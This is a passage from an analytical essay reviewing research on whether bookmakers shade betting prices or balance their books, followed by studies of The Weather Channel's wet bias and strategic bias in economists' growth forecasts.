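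| 2005 | 55% | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| 2006 | 42% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| 2007 | 51% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| 2008 | 49% | 6.2% | 5.5% |

The season that Paul and Weinbach studied was by far the best of the four for underdogs and for the simulated bookmaker. In *The Financial Consequences of Unbalanced Betting on NFL Games*, Humphreys (2011) emphasises that an unbalanced book could earn more than a balanced one. That is true of individual seasons. The average return over all four was about 5.9% at opening spreads and 5.5% at closing spreads, with a standard error of roughly 1.2 percentage points. An unbalanced book was therefore clearly profitable, but the simulations can't show that it was more profitable than a balanced one.

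### Basketball and college football

If bookmakers shade against popular teams, they should do so in other sports where the public has similar tastes. Paul and Weinbach (2008), in *Price Setting in the NBA Gambling Market*, examined 3,625 professional basketball games from three seasons, using data on the percentage of bets placed on each team from the same four bookmakers that Humphreys used. Favourites attracted 58% of the bets on average. Other things equal, the share of bets on visiting favourites was about 14 percentage points higher than on home favourites.

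The results gave little sign of shading. Underdogs covered in 50.7% of games, and in only 51.5% when more than 60% of bets were on the favourite. Visiting favourites, the most popular teams, covered 51.4% of the time, although shading should have made them cover less than half the time. On total scores, 59% of bets were on the over, but the over and the under each won about half the time.

Paul and Weinbach suggest that these bookmakers were simply trying to set accurate spreads and collect their commission over the season. Because fewer casual bettors follow each basketball game, bookmakers would gain less from shading the spreads and run more risk of losing to professionals. Paul and Weinbach also think a few large bets are unlikely to have offset the many small ones on favourites, because stake limits are lower in basketball.

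They also consider one reason a bookmaker that wanted balance might not achieve it. Suppose it takes many bets on a favourite at three points, then raises the spread to five to attract money to the underdog. If the favourite wins by four, the bookmaker has to pay both groups. Fear of this could stop a bookmaker from correcting an imbalance once betting has started. But it wouldn't explain why the bookmaker kept opening with spreads that left visiting favourites so popular.

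College football showed both patterns. Paul and Weinbach (2009), in *Sportsbook Behavior in the NCAA Football Betting Market*, found unbalanced betting throughout, but signs of shading only where the public's preferences were clearest, such as games with visiting favourites or very large spreads. In other games, each side won about half the time. A profit-maximising bookmaker could well behave like this, because shading earns nothing extra when bettors don't prefer one side. But if that explains the college results, visiting favourites in professional basketball should also have been overpriced.

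### Lopsided betting on goals

Betting was even more lopsided in European football. Flepp and colleagues had a bookmaker's data on the amounts staked on whether a match would have more than 2.5 goals, for 4,119 matches. On average, 82% of the money was on more than 2.5 goals. Flepp and colleagues attribute this to the pleasure of cheering for goals.

People who bet on the over lost 8.6% of their stakes, and people who bet on the under lost 6.8%. The difference of 1.8 percentage points is in the direction that shading would produce, but its standard error is 2.9 points. If the over and the under were about equally likely, this difference corresponds to only half a point of shading.

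The 95% confidence interval still includes shading of up to about two points. With 82% of the money on one side, two points would add about 2.4% of the handle to the bookmaker's margin, so the bookmaker could have earned money from its customers' preference for goals even though there was no detectable bias.

### DraftKings and the 2026 baseball season

DraftKings, the second-largest American sports bookmaker, now publishes each side's share of the money bet and of the number of bets. In *The Balanced Book Myth*, Whelan shows six markets on two baseball games and reports that few published splits are even close to balanced. He adds that DraftKings would not publish the figures if they could help customers beat it. He may be right, but this would rule out only fairly large price distortions. If DraftKings shaded prices enough for the unpopular side to win 52% of even bets, a customer who used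 the figures to bet on that side would still lose money at the usual commission.

Dmochowski collected these figures every hour for 1,139 Major League Baseball games between 31 May and 28 August 2026. The bets were on the run line, a handicap that usually stays at 1.5 runs. DraftKings changes the payout instead of the handicap, so the two sides need not be equally likely to win. In one example, a $1 bet on a home favourite to win by at least two runs earns $1.50, and a $1 bet on the visitor earns 56 cents. With the commission removed, those prices imply that the favourite has about a 38% chance of winning by that margin.

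On average, the share of the money bet on a home favourite was 29.6 percentage points above the share that would have balanced the book. For visiting favourites, the gap was 24.5 points. Dmochowski estimated that DraftKings made 5.20% of the total amount bet, and would have made 4.39% with balanced books. The 95% confidence interval for its actual margin runs from 0.88% to 9.35%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

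With a lean this large, each percentage point of shading against the popular side would have added about 1.35% of the handle to the expected margin. Dmochowski calculated from this that shading of more than 3.7 points in that direction would have pushed the expected margin above the confidence interval. The estimate counts every game equally because DraftKings publishes percentages rather than dollar amounts. If customers bet much more on some games than on others, DraftKings' actual margin could have been different.

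The test was good at detecting large distortions that followed the public's preferences. In simulations, it detected five points of shading 88% of the time. It detected errors of the same size only 6% of the time when their directions were unrelated to those preferences. Such errors barely change the average margin because the bookmaker gains from some and loses from others.

The test could also miss smaller amounts of shading. A single game's profit had a standard deviation of 73.8% of the handle, so the test would detect two points of shading only about 24% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 5,900 games, or nearly two and a half regular seasons. A separate comparison of prices with results found no significant errors, but it was too imprecise to rule out local errors of several points.

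### A pattern that disappeared when the games were divided

At first the data seemed to show that the public was betting more on the losing side. The home team attracted an average of 56.4% of the money in games where it failed to cover the spread, but only 50.6% in games where it covered. A gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the true averages were equal.

Dmochowski then split the games by whether the favourite was the home or the visiting team. The gap almost vanished in both groups, and neither remaining difference was statistically significant. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within each group.

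Suppose home favourites always have 75% of the money and cover in 40 of 100 games, while home underdogs always have 25% and cover in 60 of 100. Within each group, the split of the money contains no information about the result. But across both groups, the home team's average share is 45% in games where it covers and 55% in games where it doesn't, because 60 of the 100 home teams that cover are underdogs.

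Dmochowski attributes the difference in cover rates partly to favourites covering slightly less often than their prices implied. Accurate prices could produce the same pattern, since a favourite that has to win by two runs often has less than an even chance of doing so. An auditor who treated the combined gap as evidence of public error would infer a source of bookmaker profit that may not exist. This is less of a problem with point spreads.

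### Whether prices followed the money

Dmochowski found no sign in the hourly data that DraftKings raised a team's price as money accumulated on it, as a bookmaker managing its exposure would. When a home team's share of the money rose by one percentage point, the probability implied by its price changed by an estimated 0.01 points at most over the next 12 hours, and the change was never statistically significant.

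Prices did affect bets. When the home team's implied probability rose by one point, making the team a worse bet, its share of the money bet fell by about 0.2 points after four hours. Dmochowski concludes that at DraftKings the price moves first and the money follows.

DraftKings may still have learned from particular customers. The published figures don't separate successful professionals' money from fans' money, and a bookmaker could respond quickly to a few trusted bettors without responding to the overall split. Dmochowski also averaged the shares over three hours, which could hide brief reactions. The method also assumes that nothing else, such as news about an injury, was driving both bets and prices at the time of the change.

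Early bettors may have had some useful information. In 256 games with a home underdog, the money a day before the game favoured teams that went on to cover. By the start of the game that relationship had disappeared. However, games with home favourites showed no similar change, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

### How much shading each dataset allows

Researchers have reported shading in some markets and accurate pricing in others. The table converts their main results to the number of percentage points by which prices overstated the popular side's chance. The intervals come from a rough calculation that treats games as independent.

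| Data | Popular side | Estimated shading | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and Weinbach, NFL, 2006–07 | Favourites with at least 55% of the money | 7.4 | 0.4 to 14.5 |
| Humphreys, NFL, 2005–2008 | All favourites | 0.8 | −2.3 to 3.9 |
| Paul and Weinbach, NBA, 2004–05 to 2006–07 | All favourites | 0.7 | −1.0 to 2.3 |
| Flepp and colleagues, European football | More than 2.5 goals | 0.5 | −1.1 to 2.0 |
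| Dmochowski, baseball, 2026 | Side with the positive lean | 0.6 | −2.6 to 3.7 |

The first two rows cover the same season, so they aren't separate evidence. The baseball estimate comes from the bookmaker's margin and assumes that, within each type of game, how bettors split their money was unrelated to the results.

Every interval includes shading of between 0.4 and 2.0 points, so the studies that report shading and those that don't could all have observed similar behaviour by bookmakers. Four of the five intervals also include zero. These samples are too small to rule out shading of two points, which was the most profitable amount in the earlier worked example.

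The evidence against balancing is much stronger because the auditor can measure the balance of bets in almost every game. Where researchers had data on the share of money bet on each side, in the NFL, European football and baseball, they found large and predictable imbalances, so confusion between money and tickets can't explain the overall pattern. Humphreys and colleagues also rejected the balanced-book hypothesis with detailed data from later NFL seasons. The remaining possibility is that bookmakers balance their final positions by passing enough bets on to others, which customer betting data would not show.

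Bookmakers might also tolerate ordinary imbalances but act when one game threatens an unusually large loss. Percentages are a poor test of this, because a bookmaker with 80% of the money on one side can lose far more when customers have staked $10 million than when they have staked $10,000.

### Competition, transparency and changes over time

Levitt noted that NFL bookmakers offered nearly identical spreads and almost all charged the same commission. He found the lack of price competition puzzling, since one website that matched bettors with each other charged less than 1%. When bookmakers offer nearly identical spreads, customers who dislike a shaded spread have few better alternatives. Flepp and colleagues' data fit their explanation that transparent prices prevent shading, but don't test it, because the data include no similar market where prices are hard to compare.

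Competition could also explain a puzzle in the baseball data. In Levitt's model, a bookmaker has a strong reason to shade its prices if customers barely change sides when prices change. But DraftKings publishes only how the money it receives divides between the two teams. If it worsened the price on a popular team and some of that team's supporters moved to a rival, the split might change only a little even though DraftKings had lost a lot of business. The split also probably includes all the money bet so far, so it would move slowly even if new customers reacted strongly.

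The best evidence of a change over time is that the NFL totals bias disappeared in Kelly and Chen's data. By chance alone, the under's success rate would drop that much only about 0.2% of the time. Kelly and Chen report that Humphreys and colleagues had given similar reasons, including cheaper information for bettors, for why betting on home underdogs stopped being profitable.

But the timing doesn't fit every market. Professional basketball spreads already showed little sign of shading in 2004–2007, while NFL totals were still far too high then. Paul and Weinbach's explanation, that the NFL attracts more casual money, could account for this. To test it, an auditor would need to compare markets with different amounts of casual betting at the same bookmaker in the same seasons, with enough games in each to detect a point or two of shading.

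## Evidence from bookmakers' accounts, statements and treatment of customers

An auditor needs a bookmaker's ledger to find out whether the bookmaker passes excess bets on to others. Koleman Strumpf's *Illegal Sports Bookmakers* (2003) uses the ledgers of six illegal operations in and around New York City, most of them from 1995 to 2000.

### Ledgers of illegal bookmakers

The largest operation had 280 active customers and took about $521,000 in bets on an average day in the summer of 1995, nearly all on baseball. At baseball's usual commission of 2–3%, a balanced book would have earned between $10,000 and $16,000 a day. The operation's actual results ranged from a loss of $104,000 to a gain of $163,000. It never reduced its risk by laying off bets with another bookmaker.

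The operation recorded the minute of each bet, so Strumpf could compare its prices with Las Vegas prices at the same moment, which would already reflect any news. When the operation stood to lose $25,000 if a team won, it raised that team's implied probability by about 0.4 percentage points, a tiny change in the direction that exposure management predicts. It may have had little room to move its prices further, because some customers placed large bets whenever they differed from those in Las Vegas. But it could have laid off bets without changing its prices, and it chose not to.

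Strumpf concludes that the operation was roughly indifferent to risk. The evidence from laying off supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because a mildly risk-averse bookmaker wouldn't have laid off bets either. Strumpf estimates that each dollar that laying off removed from the standard deviation of annual profit would have cost about 80 cents of expected profit. Investors in stocks and bonds gave up only about 46 cents of expected return for the same reduction. In Strumpf's model, a bookmaker with a relative risk aversion of up to about 0.6, where zero means indifference to risk, wouldn't have laid off bets at 80 cents per dollar.

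A much smaller operation on Staten Island, with 54 customers, laid off bets about every other day. The standard deviation of its weekly revenue was about 29% of an average day's bets, compared with 46% at the largest operation. The Staten Island operation still left some large imbalances in place, so it was managing part of its exposure without trying to balance its book.

These records cover only a few weeks at each operation, and all the bookmakers had been arrested. Bookmakers who take more risks may be easier to catch, but Strumpf notes that tips to the police often come from customers who have lost heavily, so the sample could also over-represent successful bookmakers.

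### Different prices for different customers

Customers of the largest operation phoned in and gave a user name before they heard any prices. Most got roughly the Las Vegas price, but 26 of 263 regularly paid prices that implied a probability at least two percentage points higher than the Las Vegas price did. Only two regularly paid that much less. The customers who paid more tended to bet repeatedly on the same teams.

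About a quarter of customers almost always backed the New York Yankees when they bet on a Yankees game. Strumpf estimates that these fans paid an extra 4.2 cents per dollar bet, nearly twice the normal commission on baseball. Customers who bet against the Yankees paid about the Las Vegas price, but they would have got a bargain if the operation had overrated the team. A forecasting error would not depend on who was calling, so these prices are much better evidence of an audience-response objective than a biased public price would be.

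An auditor who phoned without a betting history would probably have heard the Las Vegas price and concluded that the operation priced accurately. The Staten Island bookmaker was easier to detect because it offered everyone the same prices and moved spreads about one point against New York teams. Personal pricing added only about 0.3 percentage points to the largest operation's margin, because most of the money came from customers who paid the ordinary price.

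### Weekly revenue in New York

Legal bookmakers rarely show outsiders their ledgers, but New York State publishes how much they take in bets and how much they keep. Whelan collected a year of weekly figures for FanDuel, DraftKings and BetMGM, the state's three largest sportsbooks. If they balanced their books, each should have kept a fairly steady share of the money bet. Instead, the shares varied a lot from week to week and tended to rise and fall together. BetMGM even lost money in one week in October 2024, which can't happen with a fully balanced book.

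Later figures show similar swings. InGame (2026) reported that New York's eight mobile sportsbooks kept 17.6% of stakes in the week ending 18 January 2026, when their revenue reached a record $96 million. Even over a whole month, the share they keep depends on results. The sportsbooks kept 9.3% in March 2026 (Altruda, 2026). The reported changes in revenue and total stakes imply that they kept about 6.6% a year earlier, when all four top seeds reached the semi-finals of the men's college basketball tournament.

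Some of this volatility could occur even if bookmakers balanced every single-game bet. Many customers bet on parlays, which pay out only if every one of several predictions is correct. Strumpf puts the commission on a two-team football or basketball parlay at 12.5%, compared with under 5% on a single bet, so a bookmaker's margin can rise when customers switch to parlays. Parlays are also hard to balance, since the bookmaker would need enough customers betting on every combination of results.

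The swings also don't rule out partial risk control. If a firm's weekly margin has a standard deviation of four percentage points, the firm may be ignoring risk, or it may have started with twice the exposure and hedged half of it. An auditor can't tell which from the swings alone, because they reflect only the risk left after hedging. It is also hard to distinguish accurate pricing from shading with these figures, because under both strategies a bookmaker usually loses when popular teams win.

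Comparing firms over the same period is more informative. In January 2026, BetMGM kept 5.5% of stakes in New York, by far the lowest share of the eight books, according to InGame (2026). Fanatics, which took a similar amount in bets, kept about 9.6%. The two firms probably took bets on many of the same games, so they must have held different positions or sold different kinds of bets.

The firms' statements to investors also point to differences between them. Legal Sports Report's *BetMGM 2024 EBITDA Expectations Unchanged Despite NFL Results* reports that a run of winning favourites in late 2024 cost FanDuel's owner $260 million in adjusted earnings, while a co-owner of BetMGM left its forecast for the year unchanged. BetMGM may have controlled its exposure better, but it was a smaller business, and the forecast may have left room for bad results.

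### What bookmakers say about themselves

Jay Kornegay, the longtime head of the Westgate Superbook in Las Vegas, has called the balanced book "a little urban legend". In an interview that Whelan quotes, Kornegay says that probably none of a day's games are balanced and that the aim is to be in the best position to win. Tadgh Hegarty, a bookmaker who has written papers with Whelan, gave a similar account. In *The Balanced Book Myth*, Whelan recalls Hegarty saying that the goal was to make as much profit as possible across all bets and that risk on individual events was part of the job.

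But Kornegay also says that bookmakers would balance every game "in a perfect world". This sounds more like a bookmaker who wants less risk but can't reduce it cheaply than one who doesn't care about risk. Others in the industry have described the objective differently. Strumpf cites a 1998 manual for legal bookmakers, by Roxborough and Rhoden, for the view that bookmakers try to eliminate risk and live on commission.

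Bookmakers can also have commercial reasons for how they describe themselves. A firm that says it only collects commission may seem less like its customers' opponent. Even a sincere bookmaker may describe the firm's policy without saying how its traders or software apply it.

Statements about particular facts are more useful. After a Sunday of games in October 2024, Scott Shelton of BetMGM Nevada said, "We needed the Steelers in a big way", according to Fox Sports' *2024 NFL Week 7 betting recap* (2024). This is good evidence that BetMGM had a large position on the Steelers game, but it doesn't show whether BetMGM wanted that position.

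Strumpf's evidence includes a recording of clerks at one illegal operation. One clerk says of a customer who had again backed the New York Knicks that "the boss is charging him four points extra". The recording is more convincing than an interview because the clerks presumably didn't expect outsiders to hear them and had no obvious reason to mislead each other. Strumpf also found the same practice in other operations' betting records.

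### Firms that take positions and firms that balance

Bookmakers may disagree about their objective partly because they have different business models. *New Entry and Strategic Group Emergence in the soccer betting market* divides them into two groups. Position-taking firms charge casual customers a high margin, discourage well-informed ones and accept the risk on each match. Book-balancing firms charge a lower margin, accept large bets from almost anyone and adjust their odds as bets come in.

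The study compares Ladbrokes, a British firm it classes as position-taking, with SBOBet, an online firm popular in South-East Asia that it classes as book-balancing. It covers 2,132 matches in six European football leagues in 2012–13, with odds recorded at eight points in the day before each match.

| Measure | Ladbrokes | SBOBet |
|---|---|---|
| Average odds changes recorded per match | 0.8 | 5.4 |
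| Excess of implied probabilities over 100%, early | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| Excess of implied probabilities over 100%, near kick-off | 7.7% | 6.4% |
| How well final odds predicted results (pseudo-R², higher is better) | 0.109 | 0.112 |

When Ladbrokes changed its odds on a favourite, it typically closed about half the gap between its odds and SBOBet's earlier ones. SBOBet's odds didn't follow Ladbrokes's. This is probably because well-informed bettors moved SBOBet's odds by betting there, and Ladbrokes learned from those odds without having to take bets from the same customers.

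SBOBet's final odds were also slightly more accurate. If the study classified the firms correctly, an auditor who assumed that the more accurate firm was the one aiming at accuracy would have chosen the wrong one.

However, the study had no data on how much money SBOBet took on each side. It classified SBOBet by its business practices, such as publishing the largest bet it would accept on each outcome. A firm trying to learn from informed customers could also accept large bets and change its odds often. SBOBet's falling margin is another reason to doubt this classification, because a risk-averse bookmaker in Lorig and colleagues' simulation charged more as the event approached. But SBOBet may have lowered its margin for other reasons, such as heavier betting close to kick-off.

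### Limits on customers

A position-taking firm can publish attractive odds and still control its losses by restricting who may bet and how much. Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, encountered such restrictions while testing a betting strategy. Using data on 479,440 football matches from 2005 to 2015, they found that the average odds across bookmakers predicted results very accurately after adjusting for commission. They then used the historical odds to simulate betting with individual bookmakers whose odds were much better than the average. The 56,435 simulated bets returned 3.5%.

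Kaunitz and colleagues tried the strategy with real money in 2016 and made $957.50 on 265 bets, a return of 8.5%. Within months, bookmakers were refusing their bets or limiting their stakes, in one case to $1.25 instead of the usual $50. The profit was small, and even when the researchers combined these results with those of an earlier trial without real money, they found that random betting would have done as well about one time in 11. The bookmakers may therefore have been reacting more to the kind of bets the researchers placed than to their winnings.

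Such limits can raise a bookmaker's profit without changing its odds. Suppose every customer risks $110 to win $100. Casual customers bet $900,000 in total and win half the time, while informed customers bet $100,000 and win 56% of the time. The bookmaker expects to make about $40,900 from the casual customers and lose $6,900 to the informed ones, for a total profit of $34,000. If it cuts the informed customers' stakes to 5% of what they wanted to bet, its expected profit rises by 19%, to about $40,600, but an auditor with only the odds and results would see no difference.

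*Commercial restrictions by betting operators* (Rhodes, 2025), by the chief executive of Britain's Gambling Commission, gives figures for 14.9 million accounts that had placed a bet in 2024. Firms had restricted 4.3% of them for commercial reasons. The most common restriction was a lower maximum stake, and more than half of the customers with a reduced limit could bet less than 10% of the normal maximum. Firms had also closed about half of all restricted accounts.

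Of the restricted accounts, 47% were in profit over their lifetime, compared with 25% of all active accounts. These figures imply that firms had restricted about 8% of winning accounts and 3% of losing ones, so they were not simply restricting every winner. Many winners are just lucky, and a skilled bettor can be behind for a long time, so a firm that wants to find skilled customers needs a better measure than profit.

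One such measure is whether a customer regularly gets better odds than those available when betting closes. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) reports that customers who consistently did this were more likely to have their limits reduced, while those who didn't were more likely to have them raised. Sportsbooks had limited 0.64% of accounts in the state as of December 2024. This is consistent with the companies' claim, reported by the Daily Hampshire Gazette, that they limit about 1% of bettors.

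The raised limits are stronger evidence of the firms' objective than the reduced ones. A firm might reduce a skilled customer's limit to manage its exposure or to increase its expected profit. But allowing an unskilled customer to bet more usually increases the firm's risk on each game, so a firm that only wanted to reduce risk would have little reason to do it. However, the regulator's analysis didn't account for how much each customer bet, so sportsbooks may have raised some limits simply because those customers wanted to place larger bets.

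The sportsbooks also left most customers' limits unchanged over six months, even when those customers' records against the closing odds had changed substantially. An auditor who looked only at current limits might therefore be measuring a decision the firm made long ago.

Since June 2026, Massachusetts has required sportsbooks to notify customers within 48 hours of limiting them and to give a specific reason, according to Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain*. *Bettors In Massachusetts Start Getting Letters On Why They’re Limited* (Edelstein, 2026) describes an early DraftKings letter, sent to a customer who openly looked for price differences between bookmakers, as largely uninformative.

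## Evidence from weather forecasters, economists and newspapers

Auditors rarely have ledgers like the ones Strumpf used. Researchers who studied weather forecasters, economists and newspapers relied mostly on published outputs, and in each case they found signs that some publishers were serving their audience at the expense of accuracy or balance. The studies differ in their methods and in how well they rule out other explanations.

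### The Weather Channel's rain forecasts

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked about 169,000 forecasts for 42 American cities against rainfall at nearby weather stations. They collected the forecasts from the channel's website between November 2004 and January 2006. Same-day forecasts of 40% to 90% were well calibrated. But when The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only 5.5% of the time.

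The company gave that 20% forecast 4,930 times, more often than any other same-day forecast. If the forecast had been accurate, it would have rained on about 986 of those occasions, but it rained on only about 271 (5.5%). Same-day forecasts were 5.2 percentage points too high on average, and this shortfall accounts for roughly four-fifths of that error. Rounding can't explain the shortfall, because the company published probabilities in steps of ten points and 5.5% would round to 10%.

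Meteorologists call this tendency to predict too much rain the wet bias. The usual explanation is that viewers don't mind an unexpectedly dry day but get angry when rain ruins a picnic. A forecaster could overstate small chances of rain to keep its viewers or to avoid their blame, and the forecasts would look the same either way. The exaggeration doesn't help a careful viewer, who could decide to carry an umbrella after an accurate forecast of a 5% chance of rain.

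Bickel and Kim suggest that the Weather Channel's software could have produced the wet bias at low probabilities without anyone trying to please viewers. Forecasters changed a description, such as "partly cloudy", rather than entering probabilities directly, and a program then made the smallest changes to the underlying figures that would fit the new description. The program counted any chance of rain up to 29% as dry. If a forecaster changed a rainy description to a dry one, the program could therefore leave the probability just below 30%, even if the forecaster thought rain very unlikely.

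### The missing 50% forecasts

The Weather Channel also avoided forecasts of 50%. Eight days ahead, it forecast a 40% chance of rain 1,255 times, a 50% chance 95 times and a 60% chance 4,082 times. These forecasts were much too confident. The nine-day forecasts followed a similar pattern, and whatever chance of rain they gave, it rained no more than 32% of the time.

According to *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), this gap was deliberate. The company believed that people would read 50% as an admission of ignorance, although 50% was more than twice the usual frequency of rain. Human forecasters rarely edited forecasts for more than six days ahead, so the company's software must have been avoiding 50% in those forecasts. In forecasts for one day ahead, which people did edit, 50% was about as common as 40% or 60%.

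The gap alone wouldn't have established the motive. CustomWeather, which supplies forecasts to other businesses, also favoured some probabilities and avoided others in its long-range forecasts. Its founder explained that the available data were too coarse to provide useful probabilities, so the company had to derive them from predicted rainfall totals.

### Forecasters facing the same weather

Bickel and colleagues compared The Weather Channel with CustomWeather and the National Weather Service, the US government's forecasting agency. They used 12.8 million forecasts for 734 weather stations from November 2008 to October 2010.

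Comparing forecasters can strengthen an inference about their incentives. An unusually dry year or a faulty rain gauge would make every forecaster appear to predict too much rain. Subtracting one forecaster's average error from another's removes the effect of these shared causes. Any remaining difference must come from the forecasters' incentives, methods or skill, or from a mismatch in the comparison. The National Weather Service is a useful comparison because it doesn't depend on advertising and so has less reason to fear losing viewers.

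The table gives each forecaster's average error in percentage points. A positive number means that it predicted too much rain.

| Forecaster | One day ahead, October–March | One day ahead, April–September | Three days ahead, October–March | Three days ahead, April–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Weather Service | −1.7 | −3.0 | −5.0 | −6.0 |
| The Weather Channel | +3.2 | +0.6 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
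| CustomWeather | −3.0 | −6.4 | −0.8 | −1.7 |

The Weather Channel predicted more rain than the National Weather Service in all four columns, by between 3.0 and 4.9 points. But the government agency's forecasts were biased too, and in the summer forecasts for the next day, that bias accounted for 3.0 points of the 3.6-point difference. An auditor without rainfall records might have attributed the whole difference to The Weather Channel's desire to please viewers.

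Part of the agency's bias may come from its website, which didn't show a 0% chance of rain and rarely showed 10%. Bickel and colleagues counted a missing probability as zero because they thought most readers would do the same. If half the forecasts were blank and the chance of rain on those days was 5%, counting the blanks as zero would by itself make the average forecast 2.5 points too low.

CustomWeather also predicted too little rain, so a commercial forecaster doesn't necessarily have a wet bias. CustomWeather's forecasts covered 24 hours, while the other two forecasters' covered 12, so its figures are harder to compare with theirs.

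The picnic explanation has another weakness. In Bickel and Kim's data, The Weather Channel overstated the next day's chance of rain by 6.4 points in the warmer months and 1.4 in the colder ones, as one might expect if viewers cared most about summer plans. But the pattern reversed in the later data.

In the Northeast, where the Weather Service and The Weather Channel covered the same hours, the Weather Service's forecasts were also more accurate overall. They improved on a constant forecast of the average rain frequency by 11–25% more than The Weather Channel's did in the colder months, and by 1–23% more in the warmer ones. Olson (2014) points out in *Accuracy of three major weather forecasting services* that The Weather Channel had the government's forecasts and data as a starting point. A company that cared only about accuracy could have copied the government's forecasts, though it might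 not have done so if it mistakenly thought its own were better.

### What an insider's admission adds

Bruce Rose, a former vice-president of The Weather Channel, told the statistician Nate Silver that if its forecasts had no bias towards rain, "we'd probably be in trouble". Curry (2012) reproduces the passage from Silver's *New York Times Magazine* article in *the weatherman is not a moron*. Rose's remark is better evidence than a general statement about wanting to serve viewers, because it concerns a bias researchers had already measured and doesn't flatter the company.

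Rose had also explained the company's forecasting process, including the editing software, to Bickel and Kim. Both explanations could be right. The software may have created the bias, and the company may have had little reason to fix it because viewers preferred forecasts that erred towards rain.

*Is “wet bias” a bad thing?*, from The Waiter's Pad, also quotes Silver as writing that the bias gets worse as forecasts become more consumer-facing and move further from the government's original data. That pattern would support the audience explanation, but forecasters further from the original data may also have less skill, so an auditor would need to separate the effect of audience from that of skill.

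### Whether the wet bias persists

By 2008–2010, The Weather Channel's average error was small or negative at most ranges up to seven days. But averages can hide errors at particular probabilities. In a conference paper using four years of data, Bickel and Floehr (2010) still found that same-day forecasts below 30% overstated the chance of rain.

Recent tests don't settle whether this continues. In *What a rain cloud really means on weather apps*, Jo Rhodes (2026) reports that a University of Reading meteorologist compared five apps in two locations over two weeks. The Weather Channel was the most accurate overall. BBC Weather was the least accurate and overestimated rain, although the BBC is a public broadcaster that doesn't depend on advertising in Britain.

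A longer Reading study of BBC Weather and the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, found that their apps rated rain more likely than not 17% of the time, while it rained only 12% of the time. A calibrated forecaster could produce the same figures, so they don't establish a wet bias on their own. For example, if a forecaster gave a 60% chance of rain on 17% of occasions and a 2% chance on the rest, and both probabilities were accurate, rain would fall about 12% of the time. To measure any wet bias, an auditor would need to compare each stated probability with how often it rained when that probability was given, as Bickel and Kim did.

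### Economists competing for attention

Economic forecasters can see their rivals' predictions. The newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* publishes dozens of forecasts of US economic growth along with their average, known as the consensus. From 1977 to 1995, the consensus was more accurate than all but one of 38 regular forecasters. Most of them could therefore have been more accurate by copying it, but many published forecasts far from it.

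In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), Laster, Bennett and Geoum argue that some of these economists were seeking publicity. Newspapers write about the year's most accurate forecaster and tend to ignore the worst. An economist who correctly predicts an unusual result gets more attention than one who shares a correct prediction with thirty others.

In an earlier version of the paper, Laster and colleagues give the expected pay from forecasting x as

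expected pay = base pay − s(x − μ)² + bP × f(x)/n(x)

where μ is the expected outcome, f(x) is the probability that the outcome will be x, and n(x) is the number of economists forecasting x. P is the value of the publicity, which the successful forecasters share equally. The weights s and b measure how much the employer rewards accuracy and publicity.

Suppose 100 economists all believe that growth has a 25% chance of being 1%, a 50% chance of being 2% and a 25% chance of being 3%. If employers reward only accuracy, everyone forecasts 2%. If they reward only publicity, 50 economists forecast 2%, 25 forecast 1% and 25 forecast 3%, because any other division would give someone a reason to change their forecast. If employers reward both, more than half forecast 2%, but some still choose 1% or 3%. Published forecasts can therefore differ even when everyone has the same beliefs. This model also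 predicts that the economists with the most to gain from publicity will be furthest from the consensus.

To test this prediction, Laster and colleagues grouped 1,197 forecasts by the forecaster's employer. They reasoned that independent consultants needed publicity most, while industrial companies used forecasts mainly for their own planning.

| Employer | Average distance from consensus (percentage points) |
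|---|---|
| Independent forecasters | 0.82 |
| Securities firms | 0.52 |
| Other organisations | 0.45 |
| Econometric modelling firms | 0.43 |
| Banks | 0.41 |
| Industrial corporations | 0.37 |

The differences fit the prediction, though the type of employer explained only 10% of the variation in forecasts' distance from the consensus. It explained less than 1% when forecasts above and below the consensus could cancel out, which counts against the idea that economists in some industries were simply optimistic about growth. Elliott and colleagues offer a simpler alternative to strategic behaviour, in which forecasters mind errors in one direction more than errors in the other. The result is also hard to reconcile with one version of this explanation, that everyone in an industry wanted to avoid the same kind of error, because their forecasts should then have moved in the same direction.

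The researchers were much less able to rule out differences in skill and temperament. Independent forecasters may have had worse data or more confidence in their own opinions, and unconventional economists may be more likely to start their own firms. The independents also had the largest errors, as expected under any of these explanations. Laster and colleagues inferred incentives from the type of employer and had no records of what economists were paid for. A stronger test would follow the same economists as they moved between employers.

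### Reputation and contests

Wanting to impress an audience can also push forecasts towards the consensus. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares economists who want to be known as well informed with economists competing to be the most accurate.

Suppose everyone initially expects growth of 2%, and an economist's private research points to 4%. If the initial expectation and the research are equally reliable, the economist's honest forecast is 3%. Clients who assume the forecast is honest can infer that the research pointed to 4%. But the economist expects growth of about 3% and would rather have clients think the research pointed to 3%, since good research should be close to actual growth. A forecast of 2.5% would give that impression.

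Clients may eventually realise what the economist is doing. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that the forecasts then become imprecise, rather than shaded towards the initial expectation. For example, the economist might be able to say credibly only that growth will be "above average".

In a contest where only the winner gains, forecasts instead become too different from one another. The economist in this example would have a reason to forecast more than 3%, because fewer rivals would choose the same number and share the prize. An auditor who finds no exaggeration can't conclude that economists are ignoring their audience, because the two incentives may cancel out. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) combines both incentives in one model.

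Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, tested for these incentives using the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They found that economists gave too little weight to public information, such as the previous survey's average, and too much to their private information. Economists who simply overreacted to news would have given too much weight to both. Economists trying to stand out would underweight public information and overweight their own, because public information pushes everyone's forecast in the same direction.

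They then applied the test to the US Federal Reserve's internal forecasts and found no overreaction or underreaction. These forecasts stay confidential for five years, so they offer little immediate publicity. Bickel and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for rain forecasts. However, the Federal Reserve's staff may just be better forecasters, and Schmidt and colleagues' results, discussed earlier, suggest that its growth forecasts have their own biases.

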